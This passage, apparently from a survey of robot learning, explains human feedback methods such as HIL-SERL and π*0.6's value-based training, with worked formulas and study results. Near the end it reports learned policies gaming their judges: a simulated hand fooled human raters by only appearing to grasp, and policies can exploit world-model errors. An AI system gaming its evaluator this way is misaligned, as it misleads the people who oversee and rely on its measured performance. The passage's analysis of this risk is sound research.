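| Inverse reinforcement learning | 6 demonstrations |
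| Ibarz and colleagues' method | 2 demonstrations, 4 rankings |

On average, the mixture produced the trajectories closest to the ideal, and participants rated it the best learner. But its advantage over behaviour cloning was statistically significant for only one of the three tasks, keeping away from a person. Teaching took about ten minutes with the mixture or behaviour cloning, and more than 15 minutes with the other two methods, which had to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Participants didn't rate the mixture as significantly easier to use than any other method.

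A mixture of feedback took about as long as six demonstrations and worked at least as well, sometimes better. With only five people per task, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage on the other two tasks. In a separate test with simulated teachers, all three kinds of feedback together worked better than any one or two of them. Corrections alone worked better than demonstrations alone. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the person seeing what the robot has learned before each correction.

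### Practice with a person standing by

All of these methods learn from a handful of human inputs. For precise or fast work, the robot usually has to practise as well. HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, makes practice on a physical robot short enough to be practical:

1. An operator typically records 20–30 demonstrations of the task.
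2. The team trains a classifier, a network that looks at camera images and decides whether the task is complete. Its decision is the robot's only reward.
3. The robot practises. The operator watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse when the robot needs correcting.
4. Meanwhile, the learning algorithm trains the policy on equal amounts of data from the demonstrations and from the practice, and regularly sends the updated policy to the robot.

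In ordinary human-gated DAgger, the policy copies the operator's corrections. In HIL-SERL, a second network learns to predict how much reward will follow each action, and the policy learns to choose actions with high predictions. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the prediction when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves it towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the policy's next action and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The reward at the end of a successful attempt therefore raises the prediction for the step before it, then for the step before that, and so on. A clumsy correction does less harm than in behaviour cloning, because the policy can learn that another action leads to success sooner.

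This also explains how a robot can become faster than its teacher. If $\gamma$ is 0.98, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.36 now and one 100 steps away is worth 0.13, so discounting rewards finishing sooner in a way that imitation does not.

Luo and colleagues report that HIL-SERL achieved nearly perfect success on almost all their tasks after 1–2.5 hours of training. The tasks included assembling parts of a computer, fitting a timing belt with two arms and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Another was flipping an object in a pan, which Zhou and colleagues' participants never managed with a SpaceMouse. HIL-SERL roughly doubled the success rate on average compared with imitation learning from the same number of human demonstrations and corrections, and the robots worked 1.8 times as fast. An earlier version of HIL-SERL used demonstrations without corrections, and Luo and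 colleagues consider the corrections crucial for the harder tasks.

Matching the number of human inputs doesn't match human time, because someone has to watch the HIL-SERL robot for the whole training session. If a twelve-second demonstration takes two minutes including resetting the scene, an operator could record 30 more demonstrations in an hour, or 75 in two and a half hours. A comparison by time would give the imitation-learning robot those extra recordings. HIL-SERL might well still do better, since more recordings of a skilled operator often don't teach a robot to recover from its own mistakes, but the published averages don't show whether it would.

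Newer methods build on the same approach. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of five real tasks with 20 demonstrations, then has the robot practise while a person corrects it with a SpaceMouse. It compares its method with HIL-SERL and human-gated DAgger, and measures how often the robot succeeds, how quickly it does so, and how much the person has to intervene. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) discusses several other methods. RaC uses human corrections to teach robots to recover during long tasks. ConRFT combines behaviour cloning with learned predictions like $Q$ to refine vision-language-action models, and HAPO uses interventions to steer such models away from unwanted motions. *Semantics-to-Contact* criticises these methods for using reinforcement learning for the whole task instead of dividing it into parts.

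### Learning from labelled attempts

Reinforcement learning that changes the policy continuously is difficult to apply to large vision-language-action models. *Physical AI* describes an alternative in which the robot collects a batch of attempts, engineers update the policy, and tests on the robot check whether it has improved before the next batch. A prominent example is π\*0.6, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe its training, which requires different things from people at each stage:

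| Stage | What people supply |
|---|---|
| General training | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, on many tasks and robots |
| Preparing for one task | Demonstrations of that task |
| Practice, one or more rounds | A label for the outcome of each attempt, and optional corrections by teleoperation |

Labelling an attempt as a success or failure takes almost no effort, but the label doesn't show which parts of the attempt were good. To identify the good parts, the method uses a value function, a network that estimates from the current images how many steps remain until success. The estimate is scaled to between −1 and 0, where 0 means the task is complete. Training uses all attempts collected so far, including failures.

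The policy then learns which actions went better than expected. The advantage of an action is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $V(o_t)$ is the estimate before the action, $V(o_{t+N})$ is the estimate $N$ steps later, and the $r_k$ are the rewards in between. Suppose a task may last up to 1,000 steps and each step costs 0.001. The robot is folding a shirt and has an estimated 400 steps left, so $V = -0.40$. Fifty steps later, it has an estimated 320 left. The advantage is $-0.05 - 0.32 + 0.40 = 0.03$, meaning that the robot is 30 steps ahead of expectations. If it had dropped the shirt and now needed 500 steps, the advantage would be −0.15.

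Software converts each advantage into a yes-or-no indicator of whether the action was an improvement, and the policy receives this indicator as an extra input during training. The policy still learns by imitating recorded actions, but it also learns which ones were improvements. When the robot works by itself, the software sets the indicator to "yes".

Bayes' rule shows why this helps. Suppose the recordings contain two ways of picking up a shirt: by the sleeve 70% of the time and by the collar 30% of the time. If 20% of the sleeve grasps and 60% of the collar grasps turn out to be improvements, then

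$$P(\text{collar} \mid \text{improvement}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.56$$

The policy now uses the better grasp most of the time, even though most of the recordings show the other one. A method that kept only the best attempts would discard much of the data, while this one also uses the bad attempts. But it can favour the collar grasp only if an operator or the robot has tried it. The corrections help because a person can show the robot a way out that it hasn't found.

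Amin and colleagues report that on some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for use in a factory. These are a company's claims about its own product, but runs this long are harder to achieve by luck than a few good attempts in a laboratory.

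The people who label attempts for π\*0.6 judge each one separately, whereas GRAPE needed pairs of better and worse attempts. The labels are cheap only because the robot has already learned to attempt the task from a huge collection of demonstrations. At the earlier price of 875 yuan an hour, every 10,000 hours of demonstrations would cost 8.75 million yuan, or about $1.25 million.

The headline gains measure the benefit of practice, which takes robot time and staff time. They don't measure how much the robot would have improved if the same staff had spent that time recording more demonstrations. *Physical AI* recommends that evaluations report the number of physical interactions and how often people intervened, as well as success rates and completion times. Those figures, along with the staff hours spent on each method, would make such comparisons much easier.

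### Replacing the judge with a trained model

HIL-SERL's classifier and π\*0.6's value function both replace judgements that a person would otherwise have to make. A network can check fifty times a second whether a shirt is nearly folded, which is too fast for a person, but its mistakes become part of what the robot learns.

A classifier's errors are most damaging at the start of training, when successes are rare. Suppose it accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. If the robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, half of the rewarded attempts are failures. Once the robot succeeds 90% of the time, fewer than 1% are. Checking many images per attempt makes it more likely that a failure will be rewarded. With a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each of 100 images, 63% of failed attempts would earn a reward at some point if the errors were independent. Neighbouring images look alike, so the figure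 would probably be lower.

These calculations also assume that errors happen by chance, but a robot that learns from reward may seek out the situations that fool its judge. The simulated hand fooled human judges by only appearing to grasp an object. In HIL-SERL, the operator is already watching and could notice a false success, which is one advantage of not automating everything.

High measured accuracy isn't enough to rule this out, as Tien and colleagues found with their spoon-feeding robot. For π\*0.6, Amin and colleagues illustrate the value function with one successful recording and one failed one, in which its estimate drops at the robot's mistakes. This is encouraging, but two recordings can't establish an error rate. *Physical AI* raises a related concern about world models, which are networks that predict the results of a robot's actions. A policy may exploit their errors to make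 its results look better than they are, so the survey recommends using world models to screen policies but not to replace tests on the robot.

A trained judge also needs something to learn from. One option is to have people rate an attempt's progress from 0 to 100 as it goes along. Yu and colleagues tested how well people do this with videos of a robot making tea. Eighteen people rated progress, and another 18 rated the quality of the robot's behaviour on the same scale. These are the average ratings at the end of each video:

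| What happened | Progress | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Everything went well | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| The robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| It failed to pick up the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| It missed the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| It dropped the cup at the beginning | 23.4 | 91.0 |

The progress ratings closely followed how much of the task the robot had completed, with correlations of 0.90–0.98. Whenever something went wrong, people also agreed more about progress than about quality. The quality ratings could be badly misleading as a measure of success. When the robot dropped the cup at the beginning and then carried on smoothly, people rated the quality of its final movements 91 out of 100.

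Rating progress took no longer than rating quality, but both were slow. In a separate test with three simpler tasks, people needed about 22 minutes to give 30 progress ratings, or 44 seconds each including the time spent watching. Christiano and colleagues' judges needed 3–5 seconds per comparison. A model trained on the ratings could spread the raters' time over thousands of attempts, although Yu and colleagues didn't train one. Its ratings would probably also depend little on how the robot reached its goal, because the raters gave almost the same final progress rating whether the robot placed the cup on the table or dropped it.
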